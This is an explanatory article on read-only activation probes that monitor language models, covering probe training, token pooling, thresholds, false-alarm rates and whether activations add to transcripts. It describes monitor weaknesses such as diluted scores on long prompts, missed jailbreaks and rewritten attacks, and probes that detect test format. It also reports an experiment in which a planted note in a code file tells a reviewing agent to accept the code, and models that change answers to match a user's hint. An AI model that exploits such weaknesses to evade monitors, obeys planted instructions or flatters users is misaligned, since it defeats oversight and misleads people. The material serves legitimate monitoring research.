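# Internal Monitoring That Does Not Affect a Model's Output: What It Can Tell Us and What It Can Change

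## What a read-only monitor is and what it can change

Internal monitoring means measuring a neural network's internal states while it processes an input. A large language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots and coding agents, produces text by doing arithmetic on long lists of numbers, and whoever runs the model can copy and analyse those numbers. Most oversight of AI systems relies instead on people or other AI models reading what a system wrote and checking what it did. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, defines a system's monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as the degree to which people can tell what the system is doing, and whether it works as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. Internal states are one source of such evidence.

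A read-only monitor measures a model's internal states without the result affecting the current response. It may reveal something that the text does not. The state it detects may drive the model's behaviour or may only reflect what the model was doing anyway. The monitor's usefulness depends on which is true and on what people do with the result.

### How a transformer produces text, and where to measure

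Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector, often a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads gather information from the vectors of the current and earlier tokens, a feed-forward network processes each token's vector on its own, and both add their results to the vector. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Its value at a given layer and token is an activation, the general word for any list of numbers that a network computes at a given layer and token while processing an input. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the work of one layer as a sum:

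hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

Here hₗ is the vector after layer l, and aₗ and fₗ are the additions from the attention heads and the feed-forward network. After the last layer the model normalises the vector, multiplies it by a matrix W with one row for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

p = softmax(W · norm(h))

The result p gives a probability for every possible next token. Software uses p to pick one token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again. Each run is called a forward pass, so an answer of a hundred tokens takes about a hundred forward passes. In each pass, the attention heads can use the vectors of all the earlier tokens.

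*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that components in different layers and at different tokens affect one another only through the residual stream, and uses the stream to sort the places where a measurement can be taken. An engineer can record what a single component adds to the stream, the stream itself, the token probabilities, or the spread of meanings across several sampled answers. Each measurement after the first loses some information. For example, the residual stream is a sum that no longer shows which component contributed what, and grouping answers by meaning discards their wording.

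Measuring uncertainty in a different place can reverse the conclusion. In an illustration with a small Qwen model, the sampled answers to a maths question agreed with one another but were wrong, so uncertainty over meanings was low even though the residual stream lay near a direction associated with uncertainty. For an opinion question, the token probabilities were misleading because they were spread over many phrasings of a single stance.

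### One reading, connected in four ways

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's activations can predict a wrong answer. They used thousands of questions, such as which country the city of Hungerford is in. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each question, before the model began its answer. Then they fitted a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from activations, to separate the questions the model went on to answer correctly from those it got wrong.

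They did this for six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. A probe fitted on general trivia also worked on questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals, where it beat the models' own stated confidence. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, it did little better than chance. A probe can therefore give an early sign that an answer is probably wrong when the question tests factual recall, but not for questions in general.

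If the score for Hungerford is low, a read-only connection records it in a log, and the user receives the same answer the model would have written without the monitor. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) describe a design that is read-only because of its timing. Extra weights attached to the model switch on only after the exchange has ended and work from the frozen states it produced, so they can't change the answer.

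A gate is a rule that uses a reading to allow, block or escalate a response. It can change what the user sees, but it doesn't alter the model's internal computation, including its probabilities for each possible answer. If Hungerford gets a low score, the gate might replace the answer with "I am not sure" or pass the question to a person. Liang and colleagues list abstaining, asking the user for clarification and reasoning for longer among the possible uses of an uncertainty reading.

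Steering changes activations during a run, usually by adding a vector, to change the output. Here, whenever the score is low, the engineer could push the residual stream along the direction that separates right answers from wrong ones. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, notes that steering acts before the model has formed its output distribution, so a change at one layer can alter later attention and the words the model chooses. Steering does not necessarily improve the answer. If the model never learned where Hungerford is, steering cannot supply that fact and might only make a wrong answer sound more confident.

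When the monitor's reading serves as a training signal, it is part of the reward or error measure that an optimiser uses to update the model's weights. The update changes the model's later answers but not its current answer about Hungerford.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, combined several of these connections in one system, so their results allow a rough comparison. Their probes flag claims in a model's long answers that are probably hallucinated, meaning false or unsupported. For each flagged claim the system opens a separate context and asks the model to maintain, retract or correct it. Further probes score the attempt, and reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards higher-scoring outputs, uses those scores. Applied to Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, the complete system cut hallucinations by 58%. Of those 58 points:

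- 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims by itself;
- 35 came from placing corrections into the answer while the model was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate;
- 13 came from the corrections resolving the flagged claims.

The largest share of the reduction therefore needed a live connection. In a variant that only saved the corrections for later viewing, the reduction was 31%, and part of that depends on the reader looking at the corrections. Inserting a correction into a half-written answer falls between gating and steering, because it leaves the existing activations alone but changes the text from which the model computes the next ones.

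### The removal test

A system's description does not always make clear how its monitor is connected. The test for read-only status is to remove the monitor and ask whether the distribution of outputs stays the same for every input. With x for the input and y for the output:

P(y | x, monitor attached) = P(y | x, monitor removed), for every x and every y

The comparison is between distributions because language models usually pick tokens at random from p, so two runs on the same question can differ even without a monitor. If both runs use the same random draws, their outputs should match token for token.

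The word "output" must mean what leaves the whole system. A gate acts after the model generates its text, so a test that compared only that text would wrongly classify the gate as read-only. The condition must also hold for every input, and a gate that blocks one response in ten thousand will probably look inert on a few hundred test questions. A finite trial can show that a monitor is not read-only, but to confirm that it is, an engineer has to trace where its result goes. The input includes the whole conversation so far. If software logs a score during the first turn and pastes it into the prompt for the second, the monitor was read-only for the first answer but is not for the second.

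The test also concerns only how the system is connected now. Prasad and colleagues could leave out every probe after training and still measure the 10% reduction, because by then the probes' influence lay in the weights. Conversely, training a module together with a model does not by itself connect the module to what the model does. *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration* (2026) describes artificial agents with built-in self-monitoring modules trained with an auxiliary loss, an extra training objective added to the main one. The modules met their own objective, but they sat outside the agents' decision pathway, their outputs became nearly constant, and the paper reports no impact on behaviour.

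A monitor that passes the removal test cannot change the response it measures, however accurate it is. Even a perfect read-only detector of wrong answers would leave users seeing just as many of them. It has an effect only when people act on its results or use them in training. For example, an operator who sees in the log that answers about minor cities often score badly can warn users, withdraw the feature or retrain the model to change later responses. Engineers also use read-only monitoring as a trial run, known as shadow deployment, in which a monitor logs its verdicts on live traffic before they let it block anything. In AISI's account, monitoring prevents harm by triggering automated safeguards or human review. With a read-only monitor, both come too late to change the response that triggered them.

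### The monitor and the state it reads

The state a monitor reads can drive the model's answer even when the monitor itself has no effect on that answer. Similarly, a car's engine needs fuel even though it runs the same with the fuel gauge disconnected.

Removing the monitor tests only whether the monitor itself affects the output. To find out whether the model uses the internal state that the monitor reads, an engineer has to change that state, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the output changes. If it does, the state is causally used. Information that a probe can recover from activations is called decodable, whether or not the model uses it.

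A probe can decode information from a model's activations even if that information does not affect the output. *Representation Without Control* (2026) warns that linearly readable representations may be "epiphenomenal", present in the activations without any causal connection to the outputs. Huang likewise treats a truth probe's success as a finding about readout, and the effect of changing the feature as a separate and stronger claim. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) fixes the direction that a probe reads and tracks whether intervening along it changes the output over the course of training. It found that the internal representations became readable before they became causal. At a single point in training, a probe may therefore accurately read a representation that does not yet affect the output.

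It is unclear whether the state behind the Hungerford reading affects the model's answer. Some of the models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested answered "I don't know" without being told to, and these refusals correlated strongly with the probe's score. The state could have caused the refusals, or something else could have caused both, such as how rarely the city's name occurs in the training data.

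### Monitoring and control in psychology

Psychologists have long distinguished monitoring from control. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) describes human memory as a system with an object-level, where learning and remembering happen, and a meta-level, which holds a model of the object-level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object-level up to the meta-level, and control is the flow back down, which modifies the object-level. The paper compares monitoring to listening on a telephone handset and control to speaking into it.

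Koriat (2007), in *Metacognitive aspects of memory*, describes a student who, while studying for an exam, keeps track of how the work is going and adjusts it. Judging that a chapter is half-learned is monitoring, and going back to reread it is control. People can do both and still learn poorly. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens report, people studied each item until they were sure they would recall it, but later recalled 49% of the items.

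Their scheme includes the read-only case, which they call a "spylike mechanism". It has information about a system but no control over it, and they compare it to a time traveller forbidden to affect history. Their account of control also fits the other connections fairly well. Control can end an action, as a gate does; change the current state of a process, as steering does; or change the process itself, as training does.

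The fit is limited because both levels belong to one mind in a person, whereas an engineer's monitor is a meta-level outside the model. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, studied the separate question of whether a model monitors itself by asking 20 models after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it. Claude Sonnet 4.6's withdrawal rate was 39 percentage points higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Five models, four of them versions of Google's Gemini, kept at least 95% of their answers whether right or wrong. Cacioli reads this second pattern as consistent with monitoring without control, but it is equally consistent with no monitoring at all. We cannot tell which from behaviour alone, which is one reason to look at activations.

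### The builder's questions, in order

Anyone who builds or judges a monitor faces five questions, and it saves work to take them in this order.

1. Is the state decodable? A probe has to recover the label on inputs unlike those it was fitted on. The answer can be yes for trivia and no for maths, as with the Hungerford probe.
2. Does the reading add to the transcript? A monitor that reads the text may do as well. Oldfield and colleagues found that access to the model's original computation, as against a re-processed version of the same exchange, raised AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best alternative. AUROC is the chance that a monitor scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.
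3. Is the state causally used? A gate can manage without a yes, since a mere correlate of error is reason enough to hold an answer back. Steering along that state cannot.
4. Can it be corrected? *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports near-perfect internal representations in a language model whose errors mechanistic methods, including the addition of a corrective vector to the residual stream, still could not correct.
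5. Who or what acts on the reading? It may be a threshold, a steering vector, a training run or a person. If the reading only goes to a log, someone has to read the log and have the authority to withdraw or retrain the model. Otherwise later responses stay the same as well.

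## Training a probe and setting its threshold

To find out whether a state is decodable, an engineer fits a probe to labeled examples and then tests it on new ones. Alain and Bengio (2016) named these small classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They fitted one at every layer of a network to see how well a linear boundary could separate the classes there, and they blocked the training signal from flowing back into the network so that it stayed unchanged. Engineers who build monitors today follow much the same procedure, but they also have to combine the scores of many tokens into one and decide how high a score should raise an alarm.

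### Labels and examples

The choice of labels determines what a probe can detect. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) wanted to detect "high-stakes" conversations, where a model's output could have serious real-world consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. They had GPT-4o rate each text from 1 to 10, labeled scores of 8 and above high-stakes and 3 and below low-stakes, and discarded the rest. A probe trained on these labels can at best reproduce GPT-4o's ratings. They acknowledge this limitation, but also found that human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o more than with one another. Discarding the ambiguous texts probably makes the test easier than real use, which includes them.

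The positive and negative examples should differ as little as possible apart from the label. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o invent pairs of situations. In one pair, a teacher's class discovers that a chemical plant is discharging waste into the sea, and another teacher's pupils are losing interest in composting. GPT-4o then wrote a message for each situation in the same tone, language and style and at roughly the same length. This produced about 8,000 training examples.

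Some labels need far fewer examples. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) fitted probes to between 10 and 590 synthetic conversations. For high-stakes situations and harmful replies, 80 examples brought a probe on Google's Gemma-3-27B-IT to within a few hundredths of its best AUROC. For whether a reply followed the user's instructions, stopping at 80 left AUROC up to 0.21 below its best. Within a single kind of conversation, the three labels were about equally easy to learn, and around ten examples of that kind typically brought half of the possible improvement. But there are many ways to ignore an instruction, and examples of one, such as refusing without reason, only partly helped the probe detect another, such as contradicting a document the user supplied, so the training set had to include each kind.

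Positive examples are often scarce. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) found that a few can be enough if the engineer has plenty of negative ones. The paper's off-policy task was spam detection, which is easy for current models, so the result may not hold for subtler behaviour. Using a language model to write more positive examples may not solve the shortage, because some of the generated spam messages were nearly identical.

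### From activations to a score

Next, the engineer runs the model on every example and saves the residual stream at one layer. McKenzie and colleagues compared the layers of Llama-3.3-70B on held-out parts of their training data. Accuracy rose until about layer 30 of 80 and then slowly fell, and they used layer 31. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind simply used the layer halfway through the model. They recommend storing the activations on disk so that an engineer can try many probes without rerunning the model.

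With the layer fixed, write hⱼ for the activation at token j. A linear probe has a vector of weights w, as long as hⱼ, and a single number b. It computes a score and turns it into a probability:

sⱼ = w · hⱼ + b

p = σ(sⱼ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−sⱼ))

The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far the activation lies along it. A score of 0 gives a probability of one half. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss over the training examples, where c is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one:

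loss = −[c · log p + (1 − c) · log(1 − p)]

Training uses ordinary logistic regression, so the loss is large when the probe gives a confident wrong answer. The model's weights stay fixed during training.

### Pooling scores over tokens

A text of a thousand tokens yields a thousand scores. The Hungerford probe avoided the problem by using only the last token of a short question, but for McKenzie and colleagues a last-token probe performed consistently poorly. Most monitors pool the scores of all n tokens into a single score S. Four common rules are:

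- **Mean:** S = (1/n) Σⱼ sⱼ
- **Moving average:** Eⱼ = α · sⱼ + (1 − α) · Eⱼ₋₁, starting from E₀ = 0, with S = maxⱼ Eⱼ
- **Attention:** S = Σⱼ aⱼ (v · hⱼ), where aⱼ = exp(q · hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q · hₖ)
- **Maximum:** S = maxⱼ sⱼ

In the moving average, α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly the influence of earlier tokens fades. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues proposed this average in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* to help probes cope with long texts. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards), uses a sliding-window average in training but a moving average in operation, because the software then has to keep only one number between tokens. An attention probe learns one direction, q, that sets how much weight each token receives, and another, v, that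 sets the score each token contributes.

Averaging token scores dilutes a short harmful passage because every harmless token counts as much as a harmful one. Suppose 50 harmful tokens score +4 each and all others score −1. In a text of 200 tokens, the mean is (200 − 150) / 200 = 0.25. In a text of 10,000 tokens, it is (200 − 9,950) / 10,000 ≈ −0.98, close to the −1 of a text with no harmful passage. The maximum is 4 in both texts. A moving average with α = 0.5 rises from −1 to about 3.8 within five harmful tokens, however long the text is.

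With attention, the dilution still happens, but it takes a longer text. If q · hⱼ is 5 higher for the harmful tokens, each one gets about 148 times the weight of a harmless token. The harmful tokens together get 43% of the weight in the 10,000-token text but only 0.7% in a text of a million tokens. Language models that check text for unsafe content can have a similar weakness. *LongGuard* (2026) measured the attention inside six of them and found that, as the input grew, the surrounding text drew attention away from the unsafe passage.

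Using the maximum has the opposite problem, since each extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scored above the threshold at random, a harmless text of a million tokens would set off the monitor about 63% of the time.

The best pooling rule depends on the label as well as the length. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), on detecting hallucinations, found that maximum pooling beat mean pooling in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, perhaps because the evidence is in only a few tokens. McKenzie and colleagues got their best results from attention, mean and a similar score-weighted average. They suggest that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of its tokens.

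### Setting the threshold

The monitor flags a case when S exceeds a threshold τ. Its recall is the share of harmful cases it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Raising τ lowers both. AUROC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, so an operator can't use it to determine the monitor's recall or false positive rate at the threshold in use.

The engineer should set τ on examples that played no part in fitting the probe, because a probe usually separates its own training examples better than new ones. The final error rates should come from yet another set, since τ now suits the data used to choose it. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of the error rates eᵢ on several validation datasets:

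τ* = argmin Σᵢ wᵢ eᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of dataset i. The team gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false alarms on harmless questions about computer security. These weights reflect a judgement about how bad each kind of error is, and the results depend on them. When the team gave missed attacks a weight of 1 rather than 5, the probe they had selected for further experiments flagged 0.2% of ordinary short prompts rather than 0.7%, but it missed 17% of short attacks rather than 9%.

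### Probes for cyber-misuse in Gemini

Kramár and colleagues wanted to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. This is a hard case because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions. The team kept the prompts for training, validation and testing separate, and left some kinds of data out of training on purpose:

- Short attacks and ordinary short prompts appeared in training, validation and testing. The ordinary user traffic in training came from one Google service and that in validation and testing from another, with no coding prompts in validation and only coding prompts in the test.
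- Harmless security questions and multi-turn conversations appeared in training and testing.
- Long prompts, known jailbreaks and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories appeared only in the test.

The short attacks had under 10,000 tokens, while the harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000. The team made the long attacks by placing a harmful request before, after or among the contents of several code repositories.

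For comparison, Gemini models were instructed to classify the same prompts. The table shows some of the results. Unless marked otherwise, the probes in it were trained only on short prompts. The error in the second column is weighted, so it isn't the share of prompts misclassified.

| Monitor | Weighted test error | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
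| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 2.04% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 2.21% | 13.4% | 0.2% | 33.9% |
| Attention probe, long prompts in training | 2.38% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 2.64% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Attention probe | 3.53% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 3.71% | 55.4% | 0.2% | 41.8% |
| Linear probe, mean | 6.18% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
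| Linear probe, moving average | 8.63% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% |

The failure on long prompts results from how the probes pool scores across tokens. The mean probe missed 14% of short attacks but nearly all the long ones, and the ordinary attention probe did little better on long attacks. The moving-average probe caught almost all the long attacks but also flagged more than one in eight harmless long prompts.

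The repair was a rolling-window probe, which computes an attention-weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest result as its score. A harmful passage is then averaged only with nearby tokens, and a single odd token has less influence than under a plain maximum. Adding long prompts to the training data worked about as well, but it made training 22 times as expensive. The team also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to try about 2,500 probe designs. It arrived at a variant of maximum pooling with an error of 2.53%. That probe's training data contained no long prompts either, but the search had used errors on long prompts as feedback, so the result was not a clean test of generalisation.

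The best probes performed nearly as well as the larger language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. One variant had an error of 2.50%, against 2.04% for Flash, although Kramár and colleagues write that it outperforms all the language models. The rolling-window probe missed 2% of known jailbreaks, compared with 9% for Flash, but missed twice as many rewritten attacks as Flash did. Its advantage over the mean-pooled linear probe may be overstated, because the team had tuned their training setup for larger probes. On a set of other classification tasks, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, whereas logistic regression from earlier work reached about 0.94.

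Google has since deployed misuse probes informed by these findings in public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues note that they studied only prompts, used one layer, and concentrated on one kind of misuse. They did not test whether a probe could flag a response partway through, and their error bars were too wide for them to recommend a single design. They also say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

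### Probes for high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes only on synthetic text and tested them on six outside datasets, which included medical records, chatbot conversations and social media posts about mental health. The mean AUROC was above 0.91, similar to that of language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters prompted or fine-tuned for the task. The probes needed about a millionth of the computation those models did, assuming the monitored model is already running and getting its activations takes no extra computation.

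That AUROC overstates how well the monitor would perform with a strict threshold. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best language model detected 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could work alone where false alarms affect users directly, and suggest using probes as a first filter before a more compute-intensive check. Adding just 32 labelled examples from the setting where the monitor would operate improved the probe. On the mental health posts, the probe did worse than almost every language model, and the researchers do not know why.

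Hand-written prompts exposed some of the cues the probe relied on. The probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but not after the researchers deleted the word "emergency". It could also fail on prompts that advocated "responsible money laundering". A request for instructions on harassing people scored lower when it came after a request for a holiday itinerary.

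### Controls for a misleading score

A probe can score well even if the model does not represent the property the probe is meant to detect. The probe may be flexible enough to learn the task on its own from any detailed input, or it may rely on another property that correlates with the label.

One simple check is to shuffle the labels, refit the probe and test it on held-out examples, where it should do no better than chance. If it does better, the test is flawed, perhaps because the same text appears in both the training and test data. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which tested language models' knowledge of geography, repeated the shuffling and refitting ten times and used the average result as a baseline.

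Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a harder check for probes that identify parts of speech. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could predict the tags only by memorising each word's tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. On ELMo, a language model, a linear probe reached 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its extra 0.1 points of accuracy on real parts of speech are therefore weak evidence that ELMo's activations contain more grammar than the linear probe could find.

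Control tasks rely on the assumption that a representation cannot contain the answers to a random task, so performance on that task reflects only the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this assumption. The paper's own probe reached 74% on random tags, which made it look the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests had suggested the opposite.

More recent work adapts the control to a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests which states from a model's written reasoning help when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could predict success from position alone. The paper therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position. All 50 of its main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the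 other.

High selectivity is not enough to show that a monitor's probe detects the target property, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes it to mean that the representation encodes that property. If every harmful example in the training set mentions explosives, a probe for explosives will do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so its selectivity will be high. To catch this problem, the engineer has to vary the suspected cue separately from the label.

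Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, did so for probes said to detect whether a model is being tested. Such probes are usually trained to separate benchmark questions from users' chats. The chats were typically less than half as long as the questions, so Devbunova matched the lengths of the two sets, and the probe still separated them almost perfectly. But when she had a language model rewrite users' requests in the format of a benchmark, the probe classed 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting them in a formal tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the format.

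Retraining the probe on both formats in both classes cut that error to 7.2%. The new test examples came from the same four sources as the training examples, so the error could be higher on examples from other sources. The retrained probe also classed every prompt from two well-known safety benchmarks as ordinary use.

Checkervarty controlled for topic in a similar way. In three of the four test sets for harmful replies, each prompt appears once with a harmful reply and once with a harmless one, so a probe that responds only to the prompt's topic scores 0.5. McKenzie and colleagues trained on one language, length, tone or style at a time and tested on the others, and accuracy changed little. A classifier they fitted to word counts alone reached 88.9% on their synthetic training data, so individual words predicted many of the labels there, but a stronger word-based classifier did far worse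 than the probe on the outside datasets.

Testing a probe on new distributions can reveal that it relies on cues nobody thought to control for. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) used 13 datasets of attacks and ordinary chat, and always tested on a dataset they had left out of training. They cite earlier probes that exceeded 98% on familiar data but had learned trigger words and failed to generalise. To improve on this, they appended a short instruction asking the model to classify the input, read the activation at the end of the instruction, and then restored the model's saved state. The response is byte-for-byte the same as it would be without the monitor, so the monitor passes the removal test. The instruction raised AUROC on unseen datasets by up to about 0.04, and it worked about as well when the classes were called "A" and "B".

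### What an alarm means when harm is rare

Even a good probe can produce mostly false alarms if harmful exchanges are rare. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 0.9 × 100 = 90 harmful exchanges and 0.001 × 999,900 ≈ 1,000 harmless ones. That makes about 1,090 alarms, of which 90, or 8%, are right. In general, if a share π of exchanges is harmful, r is the recall and f the false positive rate, the share of correct alarms is:

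precision = π · r / (π · r + (1 − π) · f)

On a test set that is half harmful, 99.9% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. McKenzie and colleagues balanced their test sets this way, which is fine for measuring recall and false positives but doesn't show what share of alarms will be correct in operation. With their 43% recall and 1% false positive rate, the service would get 43 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

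If 100 exchanges in a million are harmful, a monitor with 90% recall would need a false positive rate of about 0.009% for half its alarms to be right. A rate that low is hard to measure. Such a monitor would flag only about three prompts even in a test set as large as the 33,132 ordinary short prompts Kramár and colleagues used. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* refuses 0.05% of production traffic, or 500 exchanges in a million. If only 100 in that million were harmful, at most a fifth of those refusals could be correct.

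Flags can still be useful to a team of reviewers when only 8% of the flagged exchanges are harmful. The reviewers would read about 12 flagged exchanges for each harmful one they found, compared with 10,000 if they picked exchanges at random. But if nobody acts on the logged flags, all 100 harmful responses still go out, including the 90 the monitor flagged.

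## Checking what activations add to the transcript

A probe can pass every control for a misleading score and still detect nothing that a reader of the conversation would have missed. For example, language models that just read the same conversations did about as well as McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes probe. Critics of activation monitoring suspect that monitors mostly detect behaviour already visible in the text. Researchers test this by predicting the same labels with and without activations and comparing the scores.

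### What a fair comparison looks like

In one sense activations cannot add anything. Each activation depends only on the model's weights and the tokens up to that point:

hⱼ = F(t₁, …, tⱼ; weights)

Anyone who has the weights and the complete text, including any hidden instructions, can run the text through the model again and get the same activations, apart from rounding errors. Oldfield and colleagues did this in their main experiments because it was easier than saving the original activations. Monitors trained on the recomputed activations performed almost identically to monitors trained on the originals.

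The question is therefore a practical one. Activations show how one particular model processed the text, in a form that a small classifier may be able to read. Someone with only the text has to infer that processing, and may or may not manage it. A comparison needs the same examples, labels and train-test split for each of these predictors:

- **Text alone.** Another language model reads the transcript and predicts the label.
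- **The answer's probability margin.** This is m = log p(alternative answer) − log p(answer given). It requires access to the model's output probabilities, but no probe.
- **Activations.** A probe or a larger monitor reads the internal states.

The value of the activations is then the gain over the better of the two cheaper predictors:

gain = AUROC(activations) − max[AUROC(text), AUROC(margin)]

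The margin, m, is a stronger baseline than it looks. Suppose the label is whether a user's hint changed the model's answer. If the model gave its answer a probability of 60% and the alternative 40%, m is about −0.4, and even a small effect from the hint could easily have decided the answer. If the probabilities were 99% and 1%, m is about −4.6, and the model would probably have given the same answer without the hint.

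Several papers from 2026 compared activations with text alone and found that activations added little or nothing. According to Oldfield and colleagues, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* found that text-only baselines did as well on tests of factual recall as tools that describe activations in words. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, predictors with access to activations were no better than text-only predictors at forecasting how a model would behave under altered conditions.

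*Masked by Consensus* examined probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct, as the Hungerford probe does. The probes kept much of their accuracy when the model had processed only a description of the nouns and entities in the question. Such a probe may largely be detecting what the question is about.

Factual recall is an unlikely place to find private information, because any capable model knows many of the same facts. In a 2025 paper cited by Oldfield and colleagues, some models explained their own activations better than other models could, which is some evidence that models do have private information.

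### Original activations against a rereading

Oldfield and colleagues asked, more narrowly, whether a monitor needs the activations from the run that produced the behaviour or whether the same model's activations on a similar transcript would be enough.

They chose a label that the transcript does not display. In one task, a forum user describes a dispute, such as urging a friend to surrender in a board game, and asks whether they were in the wrong. The model answers A or B without any written reasoning. It sees each post once with a neutral prompt and once with a hint, such as "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." Write q₀ for the neutral answer, q for the answer after the hint, and q* for the answer the hint suggests. The label is:

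y = 1 if q₀ ≠ q* and q = q*

y = 0 if q₀ = q* and q = q*

The researchers kept only cases in which the model gave the answer the user suggested. The monitor has to determine whether the model would have given that answer without the suggestion.

In the other task, the model is an agent reviewing a pull request, a proposed change to a program's code. The file it retrieves contains a planted note claiming that a human has already approved the code and instructing the model to accept it. The monitor has to pick out the accepted requests that the model would have rejected without the note.

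The monitor is the set of extra weights that switch on only after the exchange. They take the form of two small matrices, A and B, at each place where they attach to the model's own weights W, and there the model computes:

h′ = (W + m · (α/R) · BA) h

Here α/R is a fixed scale, and m is 0 until a special marker token and 1 afterwards. A question such as "Would the answer have changed without the hint?" follows the marker. The added weights can use the frozen states of every earlier token at every layer, so a poor result is unlikely to come from choosing the wrong layer. To check that the monitor could detect something absent from the text, the team added a random vector, with a positive or negative sign, to the residual stream of Qwen3-14B, and the monitor learned to identify the sign.

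They then trained separate monitors on three altered versions of each transcript, but every monitor still had to predict what happened in the original run.

- **Paraphrased.** Another model rewrote the post in different words. In the code task, the instructions and the format of the retrieved file changed, but the code did not.
- **Serialized.** The original words appeared inside a single user message, with tags marking who had written what.
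- **System-prompted.** The conversation kept its words, roles and order, but a new opening instruction told the model that it was seeing a replay.

The table gives the mean AUROC over five runs. "Untrained" means that the researchers asked the model the monitor's question without training it to answer.

| Predictor | Forum, Qwen3-14B | Forum, Qwen3-32B | Forum, Gemma-4-12B | Forum, Gemma-4-31B | Code, Qwen3-14B | Code, Gemma-4-12B |
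|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Probability margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Serialized | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| System-prompted | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Original activations | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

The original activations scored higher on average than all three controls in every column, but never by more than 0.014 over the strongest control. The largest gain was for Qwen3-32B on the forum task, where the original activations put 14 more of every thousand positive-negative pairs in the right order. The strongest control misordered only about 40 pairs per thousand on that task, so the gain removed about a third of its errors.

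Of the 24 comparisons with a control or the margin, 21 had a 95% confidence interval entirely above zero. The other three involved the smaller Gemma model, and in one of them the plain probability margin scored higher than the monitor. The five runs reshuffled the same pool of examples, so they are not independent and the intervals are probably too narrow.

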